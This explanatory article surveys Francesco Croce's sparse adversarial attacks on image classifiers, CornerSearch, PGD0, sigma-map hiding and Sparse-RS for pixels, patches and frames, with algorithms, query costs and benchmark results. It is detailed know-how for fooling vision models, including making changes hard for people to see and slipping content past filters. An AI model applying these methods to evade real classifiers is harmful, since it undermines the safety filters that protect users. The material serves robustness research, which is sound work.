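# Francesco Croce's work on sparse adversarial attacks: CornerSearch and Sparse-RS

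## What makes an adversarial change sparse

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that scores an image for each possible class and picks the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier picks the wrong class, although a person would still see the same thing in it. Most research on adversarial examples concerns changes to every pixel that are too small to notice. A sparse adversarial attack instead changes only a few pixels, with no limit on how much each one changes.

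*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein at the University of Tübingen, introduced CornerSearch, an algorithm that looks for the smallest number of pixels whose change flips a classifier's decision. *Sparse-RS* (2022), which Croce wrote with Maksym Andriushchenko, Naman Singh, Nicolas Flammarion and Hein, applied random search to scattered pixels, small patches and thin borders, with a limit on how often the attacker may query the classifier. Both papers examine how secure a classifier is when an attacker may change only a few pixels but change them a lot. This mattered because researchers had trained and tested most of their "robust" classifiers against small changes spread over the whole image.

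### Attackers and how to score them

A threat model states what the attacker wants, what they know about the classifier, and which changes they may make. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to make it predict a specific wrong class chosen in advance, which is usually much harder.

A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can therefore compute gradients, which measure how the scores would respond to a tiny change in each colour value. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the scores that come back, and each submission is called a query. Croce and colleagues consider only this second case, excluding attackers who see only the winning label and those who have a similar classifier to practise on. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes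 more levels of knowledge, from an attacker who has the network and its training data to one who has only collected some inputs and outputs. An attack that works with less knowledge also works for someone who has more, so a successful black-box attack shows that the classifier is vulnerable in the white-box setting too.

Success rate and robust accuracy measure an attack's outcome. The success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the attack causes the classifier to misclassify (for a targeted attack, as the chosen class). Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still gets right after an untargeted attack. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right and an attack causes errors on 45 of those, the success rate is 50% and the robust accuracy is 45%. Both figures depend on the attack. A stronger attack may succeed on images where a weaker one failed,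 so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the real value.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training images and teaches the classifier the right labels for the attacked versions. Croce and Hein describe its standard form as one of the few defences that other researchers could not easily break. But the developer has to choose a set of changes to train against, which requires a way to measure the size of a change.

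### Four distances

A colour image stores three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 1. Each of these values is a feature. An image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in the common test collection CIFAR-10, has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 features. Four distances between an original and an altered image are in general use:

- Linf is the largest change to any single feature.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line length.
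- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- L0 is the number of pixels that differ at all. A pixel counts once if any of its three features has moved, by however little.

If an attacker doubles every change, the first three distances double but L0 stays the same, which is why mathematicians do not count L0 as a proper norm.

The table compares two changes to a 32 by 32 image with the limits, or budgets, that *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) lists as common for CIFAR-10. The first change moves every feature by 8/255, which is barely visible. The second turns one black pixel white.

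| Distance | Every feature moved by 8/255 | One black pixel turned white | Common CIFAR-10 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linf | 0.03 | 1 | 8/255 (0.03) |
| L2 | 1.74 | 1.73 | 0.5 |
| L1 | 96 | 3 | 24 |
| L0 | 1,024 pixels | 1 pixel | 360 features |

The two changes have almost the same L2 norm but are otherwise very different. The white-pixel change is about 32 times as large as the Linf budget allows and more than three times as large as the L2 budget allows, so adversarial training within either budget never includes it. A model trained this way could resist such a change only as a by-product of training on other changes.

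### Pixels or features

The L0 budget in the table counts features, while Croce and Hein count pixels, and papers write both budgets as k. An attacker who can change k pixels controls up to 3k features, three in each pixel. An attacker limited to k features can change one colour in each of k pixels, or all three colours in a third as many. Every change of k features therefore fits within a budget of k pixels, and every change of k pixels fits within a budget of 3k features. Neither statement holds in reverse, because 3k features can be spread over up to 3k pixels, so no conversion factor makes the budgets equal. Croce and colleagues treat them as two threat models and report them separately. A success rate at k = 50 means little unless the reader knows whether k counts pixels or features. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, prefer pixels as the more meaningful unit for images.

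### Why the L0 set is hard to search

The usual white-box method for Linf and L2 is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, moves the result back to the nearest allowed image, and repeats. This works reasonably well because the allowed sets are convex, meaning that every image on the straight line between two allowed images is also allowed.

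In the L0 set, an image halfway between two allowed images may not be allowed. With a budget of one pixel, one allowed image might change a pixel in the top left corner and another a pixel in the bottom right. The image halfway between them changes both pixels by half as much, which exceeds the budget. The set is made up of pieces, one for each choice of pixels, and two pieces overlap only at the original image and at images that change only the pixels they have in common. An attacker cannot move gradually from one piece to a better one.

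Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, put the number of ways to choose five pixels from a small grey image of a handwritten digit, 28 by 28 pixels, at about 2.4 × 10^12. For 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph, the usual size in the ImageNet collection, the number exceeds 10^170, and the attacker still has to pick a colour for each chosen pixel. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, note that finding the smallest L0 change is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

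Gradients are also a poor guide to which pixel to pick, because a gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, and going from black to white is a large change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports the correlation, during an attack, between the predicted and true effects of changing one more pixel. It was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine public CIFAR-10 classifiers. On ImageNet classifiers it was between -0.21 and 0.04, so the gradient gave almost no information about the true effect.

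One way around the problem is to replace L0 with L1. Zhong and colleagues describe the L1 set as the tightest convex hull of the L0 set. If no feature may move by more than 1 in either direction, the smallest convex set that contains every change of k features is the set of changes whose L1 length is at most k. L1 is therefore the closest substitute for L0 that PGD can handle, but limiting it does not guarantee sparsity. Under the common L1 limit of 24, an attacker can turn eight black pixels white or change all 3,072 features by about 2/255 each.

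Attackers can use that freedom. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran three known L1 attacks with the L1 budget fixed and a cap on how far any single feature could move. For each of 18 combinations of attack and ordinarily trained classifier, they picked the lowest cap that preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success. The median retention of 97% partly reflects this selection rule, so the low caps, from 2/255 to 32/255, are more informative. At those caps, the largest single change fell by a median of 80%, and the number of features that effectively carried the change nearly tripled. Results for adversarially trained classifiers were less regular. L1 attacks on ordinarily trained classifiers evidently do not need concentrated changes, so a test against L1 attacks cannot replace a test against sparse ones.

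The swap also has a practical problem. Modas and colleagues tried a simple L1 attack on an ImageNet classifier and fooled it on almost every image by changing 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19. But the attack had pushed colour values outside the valid range. Once they clipped the values to that range, the attack fooled the classifier on only 13% of images.

### Patches and frames

Some sparse changes have a fixed shape. An adversarial patch is a small block of the image whose pixels the attacker may set freely. Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the idea in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They used gradients to optimise a single patch over many images at random positions, sizes and rotations, so that it would work in any scene. When they placed a printed patch on a table next to a banana, the classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. In most of their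 experiments, Croce and colleagues study the easier task of fitting a square patch's content and position to one image at a time. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels covers 0.8% of a 224 by 224 image.

An adversarial frame is a thin border that the attacker can fill freely. Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, originally added the border around the picture, which left the picture intact but enlarged the image. A single border used on every image cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 76.1% to 10.5% when it was one pixel wide and to 0.4% when it was two. They also tried covering the outermost pixels with the border, which keeps the image size fixed. Accuracy then fell to 43.8% with a one-pixel border and 3.2% with a two-pixel border. Croce and colleagues use this fixed-size version. In a 224 by 224 image, a frame two pixels wide has 1,776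 pixels, 3.5% of the total.

Fixing the shape of the change leaves the attacker far fewer sets of pixels to choose from. A 20 by 20 patch has only 42,025 possible positions in a 224 by 224 image, and a frame has one, so nearly all the work goes into choosing the colours. The drawback is that the attacker has to change more pixels. An attack that can change any 400 pixels can do everything a 20 by 20 patch can, and more, but an attack with 50 scattered pixels and an attack with a patch test different things.

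### The case for studying sparse changes

Croce and Hein argue that L0 attacks are realistic because they test how a classifier would handle failed pixels, or a large change in one place such as a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windshield. An Linf attack has to adjust every pixel and every colour channel by a small, exact amount, which they call "quite unrealistic" as a model of what happens in practice. Modas and colleagues give the similar example of raindrops that catch the sun on a stop sign, and Zhong and Liu give that of broken pixels in an LED screen. Croce and colleagues add that in malware detection and text, the domain permits changes to only a few features.

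This argument is stronger for patches than for scattered pixels. Dirt and dead pixels aren't placed to do the most harm, whereas an L0 attack searches for the most harmful positions. The attacker also sets exact values at exact positions in a stored image, but a camera photographing a sticker records different values when the angle or light changes slightly. Neither the CornerSearch paper nor the Sparse-RS paper tests a printed attack with a camera. Brown and colleagues did, after optimising their patch for changes of position and scale, but it fooled a third-party phone app only when it filled a significant part of the view. A digital L0 attack is therefore not itself a physical attack. It suits someone who controls the file, such as the uploader in Żołna and colleagues' example who wants to get a forbidden video past a website's filter.

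The usual objection to sparse changes is that they are easy to see, like a white dot on a dark coat. Brown and colleagues answer that many classifiers run with nobody checking the inputs, and that a person who noticed a patch might take it for art. Croce and Hein took the objection more seriously and also designed sparse changes that are hard to see.

### Sparse attacks before CornerSearch

Several L0 attacks existed by 2019. The oldest well-known one is the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), by Papernot and colleagues. It uses gradients to rank features by how far they would push the decision towards a target class, alters the top-ranked ones, and repeats until the decision flips or it reaches the limit on changes. On handwritten digits, it reached its target class 97% of the time and altered 4% of the features on average. The one-pixel attack, as *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*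 (2019) describes it, needs only the classifier's scores. It encodes each candidate change as a position and a colour, and improves a population of candidates by differential evolution, a simple evolutionary algorithm. The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack and the Pointwise Attack start from a change that already works and undo as much of it as they can. SparseFool treats the boundary between two classes as locally flat and solves the L1 problem there while keeping colours in the valid range.

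Most of these methods add pixels to a set or remove them from it step by step, so a poor early choice can spoil all the later ones. Croce and Hein wanted to fix this weakness.

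## CornerSearch: looking for the fewest pixels

CornerSearch is an untargeted black-box attack. It first measures the effect of changing each pixel alone, then tries random combinations of the most effective single-pixel changes instead of building up its set of pixels step by step.

### Testing each pixel alone

If each of a pixel's three colour values is either 0 or 1, the pixel can have eight colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. These are the corners of the RGB colour cube, hence the attack's name. For every pixel, CornerSearch makes eight copies of the image, sets that pixel to a different one of these colours in each, and reads the scores for each copy. This takes 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 for a 224 by 224 photograph. Grey images need only black and white, so a 28 by 28 digit takes 1,568.

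If one of these copies already changes the decision, the attack stops. Otherwise it ranks the single changes. For each wrong class, it sorts them by that class's score minus the original class's score, largest first. If the image shows a cat, the top change in the "dog" ranking brings "dog" closest to overtaking "cat". One more ranking uses whichever wrong class scores highest after each change. With ten classes, there are ten rankings, all from the same 8,192 queries.

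This phase avoids the weakness of gradients that *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured, because CornerSearch makes the full-size change and observes the result instead of predicting it. This requires a large number of queries. The attack also tries only extreme colours, so it misses any pixel that does harm only at an intermediate shade.

### Drawing combinations

CornerSearch next combines single changes, starting with k = 2. It takes the top N changes in a ranking and draws k of them at random. The change at rank i has this probability on each draw:

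P(i) = (2N − 2i + 1) / N²

With N = 100, the attack draws the top-ranked change 1.99% of the time and the last one 0.01% of the time, and the top 50 changes get 75% of the draws. These odds are the same as for picking two ranks at random and keeping the better one. Several of a pixel's eight colours may rank highly, so two draws can land on the same pixel, and a combination therefore alters at most k pixels.

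In the experiments on small images, Croce and Hein drew 1,000 combinations from each of the ten rankings, which took 10,000 queries for each value of k. If none of them changed the decision, k rose by one, up to a cap of 50. An image on which every attempt failed would therefore take 490,000 queries on top of the first 8,192. Most images need far fewer, because the attack stops at its first success. Croce and colleagues later ran CornerSearch at fixed pixel budgets and reported that it used more than 17,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10 and about 600,000 on ImageNet.

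CornerSearch draws each combination from scratch, so a bad early choice doesn't constrain later ones. It also uses fewer queries than a greedy attack, which would have to repeat the whole one-pixel test after adding each pixel. The network can process the combinations in large parallel batches, whereas an evolutionary attack must score one generation before producing the next.

CornerSearch relies on the assumption that the pixels which do the most harm alone also do the most harm together. With N = 100, the attack combines only the top 1.2% of the single changes in each CIFAR-10 ranking. If two pixels are harmless alone but would fool the classifier together, and neither is in the top 100 of any ranking, CornerSearch never tries the pair. Croce and Hein did not test the assumption directly, but they traced how the attack's changes spread through a CIFAR-10 network. On average, the changes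 altered 0.21% of the input values and 19.45% of the values in the last hidden layer. The effects of separate pixels can therefore interact extensively inside the network and need not add up.

The sampling also covers a smaller share of the possible combinations as k grows. There are 4,950 ways to choose two changes from 100 but about 75 million ways to choose five, and the number of draws per ranking stays at 1,000. The pixel count CornerSearch reports is therefore an upper bound on the smallest number that would work. But chance has little effect on the overall results. Over ten runs on CIFAR-10, the success rate varied by about 0.1 percentage points and the median stayed at two pixels.

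### The 2019 comparison

Croce and Hein compared CornerSearch with five earlier attacks on the first 1,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The classifiers were Network in Network models with ordinary training. LocSearchAdv, one of the attacks in the table, is a black-box local search by Nina Narodytska and Shiva Kasiviswanathan.

| Attack | Access | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 median (mean) pixels | MNIST success | MNIST median (mean) pixels | Seconds per CIFAR-10 image |
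|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CornerSearch | black-box | 99.56% | 2 (2.75) | 97.38% | 7 (9.21) | 3.6 |
| Pointwise Attack | black-box | 100% | 3 (4.63) | 92.35% | 8 (8.82) | 22 |
| LocSearchAdv | black-box | 97.32% | not given (38.4) | 91.39% | not given (17.56) | 0.7 |
| SparseFool | white-box | 100% | 12 (16.10) | 100% | 12 (19.44) | 1.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | white-box | 100% | 11 (16.55) | 87.9% | 44 (46.04) | 283 |
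| JSMA | white-box | 100% | 47 (54.5) | 99.6% | 46 (83.92) | not given |

CornerSearch had the lowest median on both datasets, even though three of its rivals could use the network's weights. Two pixels are 0.2% of a CIFAR-10 image. Some rows are less reliable than others. Neither the code nor the models behind LocSearchAdv were available, so its results come from the original LocSearchAdv paper, and Croce and Hein had to rewrite SparseFool. SparseFool also minimises L1 length rather than the number of pixels, which puts it at a disadvantage in a comparison by pixel count.

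The cap on k lowers CornerSearch's average pixel counts, because the averages leave out images on which the attack fails, and these would have needed the most pixels. The effect is minor for small images. If each failure counted as 51 pixels, one more than the cap, the mean would rise from 2.75 to about 3.0 on CIFAR-10 and from 9.2 to about 10.3 on MNIST.

Croce and Hein also attacked a classifier for Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet that groups some of the original classes into nine broad ones. They raised the cap to 1,000 pixels and compared CornerSearch only with SparseFool, on the 89 of 100 images that the classifier got right. CornerSearch succeeded on 93.26% of them, with a median of 50 pixels and a mean of 106.7. SparseFool succeeded on all 89, with a median of 101 and a mean of 143.2. But CornerSearch's averages leave out the six images on which it failed. If each of those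 counted as 1,001 pixels, its mean would be about 167, higher than SparseFool's. Its advantage in the median is more reliable, because counting six failures would barely change the median. With a budget of 100 pixels, CornerSearch fooled the classifier on 64.0% of the images and SparseFool on 49.4%.

CornerSearch took 953 seconds per image in this test, or almost 16 minutes, while SparseFool took 17 seconds. Croce and Hein report that CornerSearch was about 55 times slower. Its running time grows with the number of pixels and with the time the network takes to process one image, and both are large here.

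Later comparisons add little independent evidence. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, surveyed 20 black-box attacks and described CornerSearch in detail. They classed it as "non-traditional" because most of the others limit L2 or Linf. They did not rerun it, so their tables repeat the 2019 success rates of 97.38% and 99.56% and leave the average number of queries blank. They also list CornerSearch among the attacks whose success rate counts misclassification alone, with no limit on queries or on the size of the change, and warn against comparing such rates with those of more restricted attacks. The warning about queries is fair, but the 2019 rates did depend on a size limit of 50 pixels.

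Zhong and Liu ran CornerSearch on a different CIFAR-10 classifier with ordinary training. With a budget of 20 pixels, CornerSearch cut the classifier's accuracy from 93.9% to 1.2%, while SparseFool cut it to 17.5%. This supports the 2019 ranking of the two attacks. Zhong and Liu tested CornerSearch on only 1,000 images because it took so much computation.

### PGD0: faster, but with a fixed budget

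For attackers who have the network's weights, Croce and Hein also adapted PGD, the standard gradient attack, to sparse changes. Their version, PGD0, looks for the most damaging change within a pixel budget k and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the classifier's error and move the colour values in the direction that increases the error.
2. Clip every value to the range from 0 to 1.
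3. Keep the k pixels with the largest gain and restore all the others to their original colours.

The gain measures how much closer the image is to the result of step 1 if a pixel keeps its clipped value instead of going back to its original one. It is the squared distance from the stepped value to the original, minus the squared distance from the stepped value to the clipped one, summed over the three colours. Suppose the gradient step raises two pixels in a greyscale image by 0.4 each. The first goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and has a gain of 0.4² = 0.16. The second goes from 0.9 to 1.3, is clipped to 1.0, and has a gain of 0.4² − 0.3² = 0.07. The first pixel has priority because it can take the full step without being clipped.

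One pixel's gain does not depend on any other pixel, so keeping the k largest gains produces exactly the nearest allowed image. This makes that image easy to find even though the L0 set is not convex, but finding the best set of pixels is still hard. After a pixel is restored, it can stay changed only if a single step gives it one of the k largest gains, while other pixels may have moved a long way over many steps. This may be why, as Zhong and Liu observed, PGD0 tends to get trapped in local maxima, where no nearby change does more damage although a different set of pixels would.

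PGD0 is fast because it needs few steps. Croce and Hein used 20 steps from each of 10 random starts, or 200 gradient computations, while CornerSearch makes 8,192 queries before it combines any pixels. PGD0 took 0.19 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 13 seconds on Restricted ImageNet, but those times are for a single value of k. It maximizes the error within k pixels without minimizing how many it changes, so an attacker who wants the smallest change has to run it again for each k. One run of CornerSearch gives the robust accuracy at every k up to its limit.

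In the 2019 tests, PGD0 was the strongest attack on MNIST for budgets of four pixels or more, and on CIFAR-10 it beat SparseFool and came close to CornerSearch. It did worse on Restricted ImageNet, where it succeeded on only 39.3% of the images with a budget of 100 pixels. On Zhong and Liu's ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, it left 0.4% robust accuracy, slightly less than CornerSearch. It was also fast enough to be practical for adversarial training.

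### The sigma-map: changes that are hard to see

A pixel at a corner of the colour cube usually stands out from its neighbours. To make changes less visible, the SparseFool paper proposed a single cap, for the whole image, on how far any colour value may move. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), a thesis that covers SparseFool, notes that a higher cap lets the attack use fewer pixels, up to a point, but makes each change easier to see. Croce and Hein object that one cap cannot suit every part of a picture, because people notice almost any change in a clear blue sky but may miss a large one in grass or fur.

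Their alternative, the sigma-map, gives each colour value its own limit. For each value, the attacker computes two standard deviations, which measure how much a set of numbers varies. The first, σx, covers the pixel and its left and right neighbours, and the second, σy, covers the pixel and its neighbours above and below. The limit uses the smaller of the two:

σ = √min(σx, σy)

The new value is then (1 + λσ) times the old one. The attacker chooses λ for each pixel, between −κ and κ, where the constant κ sets the overall strength. Suppose a colour value is 0.6, the smaller deviation is 0.04, and κ is 0.4. The square root of 0.04 is 0.2, so the value can change by at most 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.048, or about 12 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Without the square root, the limit would be 0.0096, or about 2 steps. The square root allows larger changes where the deviation is small, but still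 no change where it is zero.

In a flat area both deviations are zero, so the pixels there cannot change. Taking the smaller deviation also protects straight edges. A pixel beside a clean vertical edge may differ sharply from its left or right neighbour but match the ones above and below, so σy is zero and the pixel cannot change. The same holds for horizontal edges. Croce and Hein wanted this because a single odd pixel on a straight line is easy to spot. Pixels on a diagonal edge can still change because there is variation in both directions.

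The three colour values of a pixel share one λ, so they all rise or all fall. A reddish pixel with values 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, and σ = 0.2 for each, can go up to 0.648, 0.324 and 0.324. This keeps the proportions the same, so the pixel gets brighter without changing hue or saturation. If σ differs between the colours, this holds only approximately. For grey images, which have no hue to preserve, the attacker adds λσ to the value instead of multiplying.

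In their examples with a single global cap, Croce and Hein let each CIFAR-10 value change by up to 0.1, even in the middle of a flat sky, where the sigma-map allows no change. In a busy texture, the sigma-map can allow a larger change than the global cap. For example, its limit is 0.18 when the smaller of the two deviations is 0.25, the colour value is 0.9 and κ = 0.4.

Both attacks work with these limits. Sigma-CornerSearch tests two versions of each pixel, the brightest and the darkest that the map allows, so its first phase takes 2,048 queries on CIFAR-10 instead of 8,192. The ranking and drawing steps are unchanged. Sigma-PGD takes a gradient step, finds, for each pixel, the permitted λ that brings it closest to the result, and keeps the k pixels with the largest gain.

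### How well the hidden changes work

Keeping the changes hard to see makes the attack much weaker. Croce and Hein attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images on a normally trained classifier with a test accuracy of 88.38%. Plain CornerSearch reduced accuracy to 2.2% by changing at most 10 pixels. With 100 pixels and κ = 0.4, sigma-CornerSearch left a robust accuracy of 52.4% and sigma-PGD left 27.6%. On MNIST, with 50 pixels and κ = 0.8, sigma-CornerSearch left 80.4% and sigma-PGD left 49.2%.

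Croce and Hein call it good news that their hidden attacks succeed on only 50–70% of images for standard models. That range fits sigma-PGD, whose robust accuracies imply success rates of about 50% on MNIST and 69% on CIFAR-10, but not sigma-CornerSearch, whose rates are about 19% and 41%. They say sigma-PGD's changes are easier to see than sigma-CornerSearch's at the same κ, because sigma-PGD always uses its whole pixel budget and sometimes brightens one pixel while darkening the next. Lowering κ makes the changes less visible but also makes the attack less successful.

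Hiding the changes also takes more pixels. In one published CIFAR-10 example, Croce and Hein needed 0.2% of the pixels (about 2) for the plain attack, 1.2% (about 12) with a global cap and 7.9% (about 81) with the sigma-map. In another, the sigma-map version changed 3.3%, or about 34 pixels. They write that sigma-CornerSearch mostly uses just a few of the 100 pixels it may change, but it used many more than a few in these two examples.

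*IOI* (2024), an attack on programs that rate image and video quality, also hides its changes where the image already varies. It weights them by local variance, citing Croce and Hein as a precedent, and also divides by local brightness.

The evidence for the claim that people cannot see the changes is a set of example images, some of them enlarged, with more in the appendix. The paper reports no test with human viewers, so we don't know how often a person would notice a sigma-map change. Such a test is feasible. For *IAP* (2025), an attack that makes adversarial patches hard to see, 28 people with a background in machine learning each compared 20 pairs of clean and attacked images. They identified the attacked image 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for patches made with a rival method, MPGD.

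## Sparse-RS: random search over pixels, patches and frames

CornerSearch needs hundreds of thousands of queries to attack a photograph. Sparse-RS fixes the number of pixels it can change and tries to cause an error within a set number of queries, usually 10,000. Croce and colleagues built it on random search, an optimisation method from the 1960s that changes a candidate solution at random and keeps the change if it improves the solution.

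### The common loop

A sparse attack has to choose a set of places to change, M, and the colour values to put there, Δ. Sparse-RS starts with a random choice of both and then repeats three steps until it causes an error or runs out of queries:

1. Make a random modification of M, of Δ, or of both.
2. Apply the result to the original image and query the classifier.
3. Keep the modification if the loss fell, and discard it otherwise.

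For an untargeted attack, the loss is the margin loss, which is the score of the correct class y minus the highest score of any other class r:

L = f_y − max f_r (over all r ≠ y)

If the correct class, "cat", scores 7 and the runner-up, "dog", scores 4, the loss is 3. A modification that changes the scores to 6 and 5 lowers the loss to 1, so the attack keeps it. Once the loss is negative, the classifier is wrong. For a targeted attack, Croce and colleagues use the cross-entropy of the target class, which falls as the classifier gives that class a higher probability.

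The attack jumps directly from one allowed image to the next, so the awkward shape of the L0 set does not matter. It uses its whole pixel budget from the start and mostly sets colours to extreme values, on the assumption that bigger changes cause errors sooner. The modifications at each step get smaller over time, much as gradient methods reduce their step size near a solution.

### Swapping scattered pixels

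To change scattered pixels, the attack starts by picking k pixels at random and setting each to a random corner of the colour cube. In each iteration, it restores some of these pixels to their original colours and sets the same number of new random pixels to random corners.

The setting α_init controls how many pixels the attack swaps. The swapped share begins at half of α_init and falls in steps to one twentieth of it. With k = 50 and α_init = 0.3, the attack first swaps 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 pixels, which rounds to 8. It swaps 4 after 50 queries, 3 after 200, and 1 from query 4,000 to the end at 10,000. When Croce and colleagues kept the number constant, large swaps lowered the success rate, and small swaps succeeded about as often as the schedule but had a higher median query count.

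If the budget limits the number of features, the attack treats each pixel's three colour values as three separate grey pixels and works the same way.

### Why a few queries can be enough

Croce and colleagues analyse the swap for a linear model with d features that are each on or off. Each feature has a weight that says how much flipping it helps the attacker. To find the best k features for certain, the attacker could measure all the weights, which takes about d queries. But an attacker who is satisfied with any k of the best m features can swap one feature at a time, and if none of the initial features is among the best m, the expected number of queries is:

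E = (d − k) × k × Σ 1 / ((k − i)(m − i)), summed over i from 0 to k − 1

Suppose d = 1,000, k = 2 and m = 100, and neither of the first two chosen features is among the best 100. Any swap removes a bad feature and brings in a good one with probability 100/998, so the first success takes about 10 queries. The next useful swap has to remove the remaining bad feature, which has probability 1/2, and bring in one of the 99 remaining good ones. This takes about 20 more queries, for a total of about 30. If the attacker demands exactly the best two features (m = k), the same formula gives about 2,500 queries, more than it would take to measure all 1,000 weights.

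Random search therefore saves queries only if many different solutions are good enough. For an attack on 50 pixels of an ImageNet photograph, d = 150,528 and k = 150. By the formula, 10,000 queries are enough on average if any 150 of roughly the best 12,700 features would work.

This analysis only loosely supports the method on neural networks. Most modern networks are piecewise linear, so the analysis holds approximately near the original image, but turning a black pixel white is a large change. The effects of separate pixels also may not add up in a network as they do in a linear model, and m is unknown for a real network and image.

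*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* supplies some of the missing evidence by comparing the effect of a swap on real networks with the sum of the effects of removing one pixel and adding another. The correlation was between 0.95 and 1.00, so the two effects are nearly additive within a single swap, but this does not show that a pixel's value stays the same over hundreds of swaps.

The same paper uses a similar formula for swaps to show how much the search depends on discarding bad ones. Suppose 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful and an attack that changes 20 pixels needs 10 of the helpful ones. Random swaps find enough of them in about 300 steps on average if the attack keeps only improvements. A blind search that accepts every swap would succeed about once in 70 million steps at best. The paper also tests the effect of discarding bad proposals in its own attack, GRS, a random search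 that uses gradients to choose its proposals. Robust accuracy was 9 to 29 percentage points higher when GRS accepted every proposal than when it kept only improvements.

### Results on ordinary ImageNet classifiers

Croce and colleagues attacked two normally trained classifiers, a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50, on 500 ImageNet images, but ran CornerSearch on only 100 because it takes a lot of computation. The table gives the robust accuracy under each attack with a budget of 50 pixels, or 0.1% of the image.

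| Attack | Access | Query limit | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | black-box | 10,000 | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| PGD0 | white-box | none | 13.0% | 18.8% |
| CornerSearch | black-box | 600,000 | 18% | 28% |
| PGD0 with estimated gradients | black-box | 10,000 | 38.6% | 48.2% |

Sparse-RS needed a median of 88 queries on VGG and 150 on ResNet. The means were much higher, at 737 and 1,176, because a few difficult images took most or all of the query limit. When allowed to change 150 pixels, it caused an error on every image that the classifiers had got right, with a median of 25 queries on VGG and 49 on ResNet.

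Sparse-RS beat PGD0 without using gradients, which is surprising because PGD0 had them. PGD0 did have less computation, since its 2,000 steps equal about 6,000 queries if a gradient takes as much computation as two queries. More importantly, PGD0 was a fairly weak white-box attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares Sparse-RS with Sparse-PGD, the newer white-box attack by Zhong and Liu, on 1,000 images and an ordinary ResNet-50. With 50 pixels, Sparse-RS left 5.3% robust accuracy, close to the 2022 figure, and the better version of Sparse-PGD left 3.7%. Sparse-RS was stronger with 20 pixels (20.0% against 23.9%) and weaker with 100 (1.7% against 0.3%). So the 2022 result holds for the gradient attacks of the time, but whether Sparse-RS beats Sparse-PGD depends on the number of pixels.

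Targeted attacks are harder, so Croce and colleagues allowed 150 pixels and 100,000 queries. Sparse-RS reached the chosen class on 98.2% of images for VGG and 95.6% for ResNet, against 62.8% and 67.8% for PGD0. CornerSearch, which they had designed for untargeted attacks, succeeded on 3% and 2%. The only white-box attack to beat Sparse-RS was PDPGD, a gradient attack by Matyasko and Chau. With a budget of 150 features instead of pixels, it succeeded on 92.8% of images for VGG and 94.2% for ResNet, against 90.8% and 80.0% for Sparse-RS.

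Croce and colleagues also tested Sparse-RS on an Android malware detector, where the attacker could only add entries to an app's manifest. It beat JSMA and PGD0 with estimated gradients when few queries were allowed.

### Patches: moving and repainting

Patch-RS, the version of Sparse-RS for patches, changes either the patch's position or its content in each iteration. In untargeted attacks, it repeats a cycle of four content changes followed by one position change. In targeted attacks, it makes nine content changes for each position change.

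The patch begins as a black square covered with 1,000 smaller squares of random size, position and corner colour. Patch-RS changes the content by painting another random square inside the patch. In a 20 by 20 patch, these squares start about 13 pixels wide and shrink to single pixels. Towards the end, the attack changes one colour channel of one pixel at a time. Patch-RS changes the position by shifting the patch a random distance, at first up to three quarters of the image's width in either direction. This limit falls steadily to zero, so the patch barely moves near the end, while the attack refines its colours.

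Most of this design comes from Square Attack, an earlier random search by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues for L2 and Linf changes. When Croce and colleagues used Square Attack in the loop, it succeeded on 85.6% of images for VGG. The new starting pattern and the single-channel changes together raised this to 87.8%.

The rival black-box attack, TPA by Yang and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to place patches from a ready-made collection of textures. TPA succeeded on 46.1% of images for VGG and 49.0% for ResNet, compared with 87.8% and 79.5% for Patch-RS. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TPA because Yang and colleagues mainly used it to place several patches on one image.

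### Frames: squares that overlap the border

Square Attack does poorly on frames because its squares have to fit inside the perturbed area, so in a frame two pixels wide they can be at most two pixels wide. Frame-RS instead picks a pixel in the frame, makes it a corner of a larger square, and recolours only the part of the square that overlaps the frame. This often produces a long strip of one colour, or an L-shape at a corner of the image.

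With a frame two pixels wide, Frame-RS succeeded on 90.2% of images for VGG and 94.0% for ResNet, about 12 to 13 percentage points more than Square Attack. The paper gives the size of this frame as 1,176 pixels, which appears to be a misprint for 1,776.

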